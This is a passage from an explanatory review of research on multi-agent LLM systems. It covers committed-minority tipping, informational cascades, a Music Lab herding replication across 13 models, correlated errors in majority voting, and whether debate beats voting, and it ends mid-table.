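When there are more than two options, a committed minority can change a group's convention indirectly. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied naming games with sets of eight conventions, including words for emotions. For each pair of conventions, they calculated the share of committed agents needed to move a very large group from one to the other, using four open models. In DeepSeek groups, 3% of the agents could replace one emotion word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

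Moving a group from one word to another sometimes took fewer committed agents when the group went through an intermediate word, but fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word had a lower combined threshold than the direct route. Some indirect routes allowed a change that no number of committed agents could achieve directly. In one DeepSeek example, however, the target was a word that groups abandoned on their own when the original word was available. The indirect route worked because the calculation removed each displaced word from the options, so the group would presumably return to the original word if it became available again.

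Flint and colleagues also studied when the minority could leave. With three options available, it could often leave before the group had fully converged, and the group would finish the change without it. This shortened the minority's campaign in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Leaving too early was risky, because the third option won in 3% to 13% of cases. A smaller minority could also succeed by changing its message. In one Qwen example, converting the group directly took 17% of the agents, but 14% were enough if they briefly promoted a third word first. If they promoted it for too long, the group settled on that word instead.

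The effects were smaller when agents wrote posts instead of choosing names. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated online discussions among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users, then added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. Opposition to capitalism rose from 2% to 35% and opposition to abortion from 7.5% to 20%, but opposition to feminism rose by only half a percentage point. The minority's position did not win a majority on any of the four topics tested.

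In the discussions of abortion, 5 or 20 committed agents had no detectable effect, and the first clear effect appeared with 40, or 17% of all agents. When 80 committed agents left after 10 rounds, opposition ended only 1 percentage point higher than without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. He and colleagues describe leaving after 30 rounds as equivalent to staying for all 50, but in their main experiment, agents that stayed raised opposition by 12.5 points. The evidence therefore supports some lasting change, but not the claim that leaving made no difference.

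A small minority can have a large effect if many agents see its posts. In a separate simulation with 50 ordinary agents, a single committed agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition from 10% to 43%. When only half the group could see its posts, opposition reached 23%. But 80 agents in the larger simulation had almost no effect when they posted only once every eight rounds.

A tipping point may also disappear if agents can hold a belief to different degrees. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent had a numerical belief, and the researchers prescribed how stubborn it was and how it updated that belief. A minority that never changed its belief gradually pulled the majority towards it. This result does not show how models would behave without the prescribed rules.

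Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's. Their confidence sometimes moved away from the peer's or became more extreme than either starting position. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the model's own drift and the wording of messages largely determined where the group ended. Groups running on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. If a model's beliefs keep drifting in one direction regardless of the group's starting beliefs, a temporary minority might speed up or delay the outcome without changing it.

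## How do early choices lock a group into a worse option?

A group can settle on the worse of two options even if nobody promotes it and every member reasons well. This can happen when agents choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Economists developed the theory for human groups in 1992.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. Suppose the one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that tip, which cancels out his own tip for B, so he goes by the original odds and chooses A too. He would have chosen A whatever his tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice.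 The third diner is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, and all 100 end up at A. If the second diner had followed his own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade. An agent is in a cascade when its best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

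### Why a lead of two is enough

Suppose that two options are equally likely to be the better one, and that each agent has one piece of independent evidence, which is right 70% of the time. An agent that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own, a rule that Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, also use. The agents then choose as follows:

1. The first agent follows its own evidence, so its choice reveals that evidence.
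2. The second agent also follows its own evidence, because one opposing choice only produces a tie.
3. If the first two chose differently, their evidence cancels out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.
4. If the first two both chose A, the third agent chooses A even if its own evidence favours B. The odds in favour of A are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, a probability of 70%.
5. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A anyway, so it learns nothing from that choice and also chooses A, as does everyone after it.

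Both agents in a pair are right with a probability of 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong with a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%.

Only about 1% of groups are still undecided after ten agents. A larger group does no better, because no agent's evidence affects the group's choice once the cascade has begun. By contrast, a majority vote among 101 agents that chose independently would almost never be wrong.

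If the thousandth agent understands the process, it gives the group an 84.5% chance of being right before looking at its own evidence, the same as the third agent did. An agent that treated the 999 earlier choices as separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident, believing the group was almost certainly right.

The tie rule matters more than it may seem to. In the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an agent facing a tie tosses a coin. The second agent then sometimes copies the first against its own evidence, and the third can't tell. The chance of a wrong cascade changes from (1 − p)²/[p² + (1 − p)²] to (1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the reliability of each agent's evidence:

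| Evidence is right | Agent alone is wrong | Wrong cascade, ties broken by own evidence | Wrong cascade, ties broken by a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

If each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time and agents break ties by tossing a coin, seeing all the earlier choices lowers the error rate only from 30% to about 25%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a slightly overconfident second agent would help the group, because it would always follow its own evidence, and later agents could then infer that evidence from its choice.

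A group does worse when its first agent is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first agent's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second agent defers to the first, and so does every later one. The group is then wrong 29% of the time instead of 15.5%. According to the survey, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which reduces this problem.

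### What breaks a cascade

In the naming game, a name becomes more useful as more agents adopt it, so an established name is hard to displace. An informational cascade does not get stronger as more agents join, because it reflects only the evidence of the few agents that chose before it began.

One new piece of public evidence against the group's choice can therefore break the cascade, even if that evidence is only as reliable as a single agent's. In the 70% example, it reduces the lead from two to one. If the next agent's own evidence also opposes the group's choice, that agent faces a tie and follows its own evidence, so choices again reveal what evidence agents have. If the original cascade was wrong, the group ends up in a correct cascade 59% of the time. If it was right and the new evidence was misleading, the group returns to the correct option 95% of the time.

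Repeated releases of public evidence make a correct cascade much more likely than a single release does. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the outcome after 1,000 people had chosen, assuming that each person's own evidence was right 75% of the time and that ties were settled by coin toss. The group was in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, 86% with one release on average, and 98% with ten.

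An agent that arrives later with better evidence can also break a cascade. In the 70% example, its evidence would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time to outweigh a lead of two. Agents can also go back to their own evidence if they merely suspect that the better option has changed.

Groups can also avoid forming a cascade so early. If agents share their evidence along with their choices, the evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually finds the right answer. Reporting confidence instead of a bare choice can have a similar effect, because each report still depends on the agent's own evidence. Banerjee suggests hiding earlier choices from the first few people. In the 70% example, hiding them from the first eleven agents would cut the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to about 5%.

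Whoever controls the evidence can also exploit the process. Arghal and colleagues modelled a planner that decides how informative each agent's evidence is. A planner trying to get everyone to choose a particular option, whether or not it is correct, sometimes does best by making the evidence less informative. When language models played both the planner and the agents, the planner broadly behaved as the theory predicted, with some departures.

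Cascade theory assumes that agents know how reliable everyone's evidence is and recognise when a choice adds no information. Language models may do neither, and if they treat each additional follower as fresh evidence, a cascade among them should be harder to break than the theory predicts.

### The Music Lab

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a popular option won through luck or quality, because we can observe only one course of events. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by letting the same market develop separately in several groups. They gave 14,341 people a choice of 48 unfamiliar songs to listen to and download. In each of two experiments, some people chose songs in an independent world, with no information about what others had done. The rest entered one of eight influence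 worlds, where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

The influence worlds had bigger hits than the independent world, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent world, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues note that this pattern resembles an informational cascade but is not identical to one, because cascade theory is about choices between two options.

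People's early mistakes often faded with time. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the apparent popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real for most songs, but some of the most appealing ones eventually recovered. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed earlier experiments in which social information at first heavily favoured inferior options, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. In a new experiment that ran until popularity settled, the better option won every trial.

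### The same test with 13 models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in October 2026 (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned a song's popularity in training. Each agent had an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing any audio, and decided which of the four to recommend.

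Each of the 13 models had 17 worlds, and all the agents in a world ran on the same model:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, which saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- Eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents each, which also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song.
- Eight worlds with strong influence had 720 agents each, which saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

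In total, 168,480 agents took part. An early recommendation could make later agents more likely to pick a song's title and then more likely to recommend the song after reading it. A song that nobody picked could not receive a recommendation, however good its lyrics were.

There is no correct answer to which song is best, so "worse" here means less popular with agents that chose independently. To measure how far an influence world departed from independent judgement, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

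D = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i),

where p_i is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and q_i is its share in the independent world. D is zero when the shares are identical.

Average divergence (D) was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. D grows faster than the change in shares, so a ninefold difference does not mean that nine times as many agents changed their choices. If two songs would each get half the recommendations without influence, a 90–10 split has about 18 times the divergence of a 60–40 split, although the shares have moved only four times as far.

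The comparison with humans is also loose. People in the original study heard songs by real bands, decided how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human results a qualitative benchmark. They also note that people strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models did not. Some of the apparent social influence on people in the strong-influence condition may therefore be a preference for the top of the list. If so, the comparison understates how much more the models responded to popularity than people did in that condition.

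### The first 30 agents

To test how much early choices mattered, the researchers correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between the song's share in the influence world and its share in the independent world, which measures its appeal:

| Group | Correlation with appeal: weak | strong | First 30 with later agents: weak | strong |
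|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

The choices of a world's first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent world did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. Agents running on the same model have similar tastes, so a high correlation between early and late choices doesn't prove influence by itself. But the independent world has 1,440 agents and should measure those tastes much better than 30 agents can. If the first 30 still predict later choices better, the history of that particular world must matter.

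The parallel worlds also ended up with different winning songs. Under weak influence, a song's share of recommendations varied more between worlds for every model than for people. Under strong influence, it varied slightly less for three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) than for people.

### Do the models correct themselves?

The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half correlated with the songs' appeal. The later half excluded the earlier recommendations, so a higher correlation there means that new choices had moved closer to independent judgement.

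For people, the correlation rose in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. For the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A change near zero is not always a failure, because a model that follows appeal closely from the start has little to correct. It is more worrying for a model such as Gemma 3 4B, whose choices were only weakly related to appeal under strong influence. The models might have corrected themselves in worlds with more than 720 agents.

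Models that reason before answering were less susceptible to influence. The other models' choices diverged from independent judgement 2.4 times as far as theirs under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. More capable models also diverged less. The rank correlation between divergence and a composite capability score was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence.

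The reasoning models also scored higher on general ability, averaging 32 against 11 for the others, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of reasoning and ability. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, lacked the advantage that the other four had under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but think that harder tasks, social pressure or incentives to agree could make them more susceptible.

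Limiting agents to four songs also contributed to the herding. When agents could pick 12 titles instead of 4, their choices diverged less and varied less between worlds, although the main patterns remained. A developer could therefore reduce the effect by having agents examine more options before recommending any.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Running thousands of agents to find out whether an early lead will grow is expensive. In a November 2026 study, Baumann and Starnini measured how one agent responds when its contacts share a post, and tested whether such measurements can predict what a whole network does. "Cascade" here means only that a post spreads. The agents have no private evidence, and sharing the post is neither correct nor incorrect.

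Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, shared a post at the start. Each of the others decided whether to share it whenever more of its contacts had done so, and no agent could take a post back. The prediction has three steps:

1. Measure f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post at a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared it.
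2. Work out the probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have. This is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

   F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

3. Use F to calculate how many agents share when a given proportion of their contacts do. This gives a new proportion for the contacts, and the calculation repeats until the proportion stops changing.

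Repeated exposure can make a post spread even if an agent would probably not share it after any single exposure. For example, if an agent shares a post with a probability of 0.1 after one contact has shared it, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three, the chance that it has shared the post by the third exposure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations on three kinds of network, including the proportion of seeds at which a post began to reach most agents. Baumann and Starnini expected this because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, m and k, so the measured response accounted for everything that could affect their decisions.

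Agents with many contacts share a post after a smaller proportion of those contacts have shared it, so the prediction fails if it uses a single curve averaged over all numbers of contacts. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the averaged curve predicted that a post would take off from almost no seeds. With the full measurements, between 4% and 13% of the agents had to be seeds, depending on the post.

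For the post about gun rights, the averaged curve instead underestimated sharing in a sparse network. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the curve gave the agent a 45% chance of sharing it, but the measured figure was 82%. The curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that could start from fewer than 2% of the agents and reach about 73%. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, a developer can't correct it from the network's structure alone.

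The averaging error disappears when every agent has the same number of contacts, and it grows as those numbers become more unequal. Applying the response measured in one large group to every agent also failed, even when all agents had the same number of contacts, because that number differed from the size of the group.

Measuring every case for agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post, even for one small model and one prompt. Agents with memory would need further measurements, because the formula for F treats each refusal as independent of the last. If an agent that has refused a post once tends to keep refusing it, the formula will overestimate how far the post spreads.

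## When is the majority right, and does discussion help?

In a cascade, later agents stop acting on their own evidence, so that evidence is wasted. A group avoids this if every agent answers before seeing any others' answers, and the group then adopts the most common answer. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when such a vote is more accurate than a single voter.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

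Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability p and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is wrong does not change the odds that another is. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches zero.

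Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the same sum is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them. Eleven voters need at least six right votes, which they get about 75% of the time, and 101 voters reach a right majority about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 25% and 2%.

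The probability p applies to a single question, not to a whole exam. A model that scores 60% on an exam might always answer the same 60% of the questions correctly and always get the rest wrong. A vote among eleven of its answers to each question would then also score 60%.

When there are more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, because it only has to be the most common one. Suppose each voter picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If ties are settled at random, a group of 11 voters chooses correctly about 63% of the time, and a group of 101 about 99%. But if one wrong answer attracts 45% of the votes and the right one 40%, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

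Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version. If there are K options and the right answer leads the next most likely one by a probability of Δ, then N independent voters choose correctly with a probability of at least

1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²],

provided that N is greater than K/Δ². The guarantee is loose. In the example with four options, it applies only to groups of more than 100, although much smaller groups already benefit from voting.

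### How shared mistakes shrink a group

Voters who make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. To measure how much their mistakes overlap, researchers mark each voter's answers as right or wrong and calculate the correlation ρ between the voters' errors. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Voting works because the share of voters who are wrong varies less in a larger group. If v is the variance of one voter's errors, the variance of that share is v/n for n independent voters and (v/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] for voters whose errors correlate. The second variance is the same as that of a smaller, independent group with

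n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

members, the effective number of voters. For eleven voters with ρ = 0.5, this is 11/6, or about 1.8. No matter how many more voters join, it stays below 1/ρ, which is 2.

The effective number does not say how often the majority will be right, because that also depends on which voters share which mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading advice from language models, uses a simple assumption about this. Each question has its own probability that a voter gets it right, this probability varies between questions according to a beta distribution, and the voters are otherwise independent. Under that assumption, eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time on average do as follows:

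| Correlation of errors | Effective number of voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between voters removes about two-thirds of the benefit of voting. The three models in the trading study, from the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% for three independent voters.

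### How often different models make the same mistake

Trading advice is an extreme case, but models also share mistakes on ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures.

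Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this by estimating from other models how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They measured how differently two models write by how well a file-compression program could compress their responses together. Among 38 models, pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups.

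Correlated errors can remove much of the benefit of voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

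The correct label in that test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. Kohli's adjustment of the prediction for this disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, so such ambiguity is unlikely to account for most of it.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation, since accurate models will all disagree with a wrong label, and wrong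 labels account for a larger share of apparent errors when real errors are rare.

Adding weaker models can make a group more independent without making it much more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six frontier models, the effective number of voters doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three best models reached by themselves. On a set of safety judgements, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed group scored highest.

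Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Consulting all three therefore adds little to consulting one.

Giving voters different information can help even if they run on the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three used the same model, but each received different examples or a different stretch of the recording, and they tended to make different mistakes. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

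### Unanimous and wrong

Even a unanimous vote can be unreliable if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's study, unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) examined votes among eight answers from a single model, Qwen3-8B, to medical questions. *TTRL* uses this kind of vote as a training target. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed immediately on 59% of the questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous votes (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the model was unanimous less often, but 79.0% of its unanimous votes were wrong. Because these are repeated samples from one small model, they are weak evidence of how often several different models, or several doctors, would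 be unanimously wrong.

When all eight of a model's answers agree, counting votes cannot show whether they are right. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, showed them to the model and asked for eight new answers. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3–5.5% of those where it had been right. The changes came from the documents, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without them changed none of the 746 votes.

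Most wrong answers passed this test, and an answer that fails it is not necessarily wrong. At those rates, 14 to 27 of 100 wrong votes would be reversed, along with 21 to 36 of 646 right ones. A reversal justifies having a doctor check the answer, but not replacing it automatically.

When the eight answers disagreed, the system searched for evidence, showed the model its earlier answers and asked again until all eight agreed or eight rounds had passed. Agreement that took longer was less reliable, and 58.2% of the questions settled in the fourth round got a wrong answer. Harder questions probably take longer to settle, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. The prompt also told the model to become more certain in later rounds, which could produce agreement without a new reason for it.

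### How a debate works

Voting ignores the reasons behind the answers. If agents could read each other's reasoning, one agent that had spotted a mistake might convince the rest. Multi-agent debate tries to achieve this. In the version that Choi and colleagues tested, five agents running on the same model follow these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. Each agent receives the question again, with the other agents' full responses and its own previous one, and an instruction to use these opinions as advice in revising its answer.
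3. The agents all revise at the same time, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

A fair test has to compare the final answer with a vote taken after step 1, not with a single agent's answer. Otherwise debate gets the credit for what the vote does. Choi and colleagues made this comparison on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, likely sentence endings and people's preferences between responses. The average accuracies were:

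| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best for both Qwen and Llama, although two rounds of debate produced three times as many answers. The Qwen average is misleading because almost all of the gap comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote led more broadly, on five of the seven sets. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, showed little difference between voting and debate on the sets the researchers tried.

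Some earlier studies had reported that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues attribute part of this to the software that extracts the answer from a model's response. On the school mathematics problems, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3% with an earlier study's extraction method. When the researchers told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier method had marked many correct answers as wrong, which apparently lowered voting's score more.

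### Why expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. They represent a belief as a count for each answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

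Suppose it reads an answer from a peer with the same belief:

- With a probability of 60%, the peer gives the right answer. The counts become 4 to 2, and the agent's belief rises to 66.7%.
- With a probability of 40%, the peer gives the wrong answer. The counts become 3 to 3, and the belief falls to 50%.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before. Reading more answers doesn't change this. Five answers from such agents contain three right ones and two wrong ones on average, which gives counts of 6 to 4. In general, if an agent has S counts in total and a belief of p, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief is

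(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A belief that behaves this way can rise or fall a long way in a single debate, but the changes cancel out on average. Similarly, an agent that switches answers without judging them gains nothing, on average, from peers who are only as accurate as itself.

Even if debate leaves the agents' average belief in the correct answer unchanged, a vote after the debate can be less accurate than one before it. In the example, five agents that vote immediately are right 68.3% of the time. If they first read all five answers and then answer again, each is still right 60% of the time, but their majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Their errors are now correlated because they have all read the same answers. When most of the first answers happen to be wrong, all the agents' beliefs in the correct answer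 fall together.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- An agent adds the same count for every answer it reads, whether that answer came with a convincing argument, a poor one or none.
- An agent's answer is a random draw in proportion to its counts.
- An agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. This holds if identical agents all read each other's answers. It can fail if they are arranged in a line or a ring.

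Choi and colleagues compared the theory with the agents' average accuracy over five rounds of debate, which stayed nearly flat on most question sets. Formal logic was an exception, with Qwen's average falling from 49.4% to 40.5%. The theory also seems not to account for a change at the start of debate. Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic in the first debate round, compared with 81.4% for the model alone. Reading other answers may therefore have lowered accuracy immediately, even if accuracy stayed flat in later rounds.

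### What could give discussion an upward pull

The first assumption is the easiest to question, because a good argument should have more influence than a bad one. In El and colleagues' mathematical discussions, correct agents had more influence than incorrect ones, which is the kind of asymmetry the proof excludes.

A rival theory assumes such an asymmetry. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the vote under certain conditions. One condition is that at least one starting response fits the truth better than any alternative, so later agents can recognise it and build on it. The two proofs are compatible because one treats a right answer as more informative than a wrong one, while the other gives them equal weight. Which proof describes a real debate depends on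 how well the agents can judge an argument.

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make agents keep any correct answer they gave, which let them estimate how much a pull towards the truth could help. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy reached 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. A real debate has no answer key, so the researchers also tried making agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, this scored 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but no better than the vote.

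Weighting answers by confidence could move agents toward the correct answer without an answer key. Suppose that the agent with counts of 3 to 2 in favor of the correct answer adds two counts for a confident answer and one for a hesitant answer. If its peer is confident when right and hesitant when wrong, the counts have a 60% chance of becoming 5 to 2 and a 40% chance of becoming 3 to 3, so the agent's expected belief in the correct answer rises from 60% to 62.9%. But if the peer is confident only when it is wrong, the expected belief falls to 57.1%. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that belief in the correct answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so the researchers trained agents to report their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10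 and to use the confidence of others.

More varied starting answers also help by making it more likely that at least one is right. Zhu and colleagues had a model produce ten answers and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of having at least one right answer at the start from 79% to 91%. It does not change how agents respond to each other, so under the constant-belief assumptions, the debate itself is still not expected to move them toward the right answer. Choosing for variety can also replace repeated right answers with different wrong ones.

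A model could also learn to judge the answers it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to Choi's model as a "private critique", which contributes its own counts after the agent has read the others. The agent's expected belief then changes by

δ/(S + C),

where S is the total of its existing counts and C is the number it adds in the round. The numerator δ is the count that the critique gives the right answer, minus what it would give if it merely repeated the agent's existing belief. For example, an agent with counts of 3 to 2 reads five answers and adds a critique worth one count, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises by 0.2/11, or 1.8 percentage points. If δ stays the same, the next round adds only 1.2 points, because the agent already has 11 counts. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more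 alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the benefit of debate to peak early and then sometimes decline.

### The 2026 tests

Zhu and colleagues tested confidence and variety with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using five agents and five rounds. These are some of the results, with MMLU scores for the whole exam:

| Method | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GPQA |
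|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 76.4% | 71.1% | 33.5% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.3% | 68.7% | 33.4% | 32.1% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 76.9% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 71.3% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

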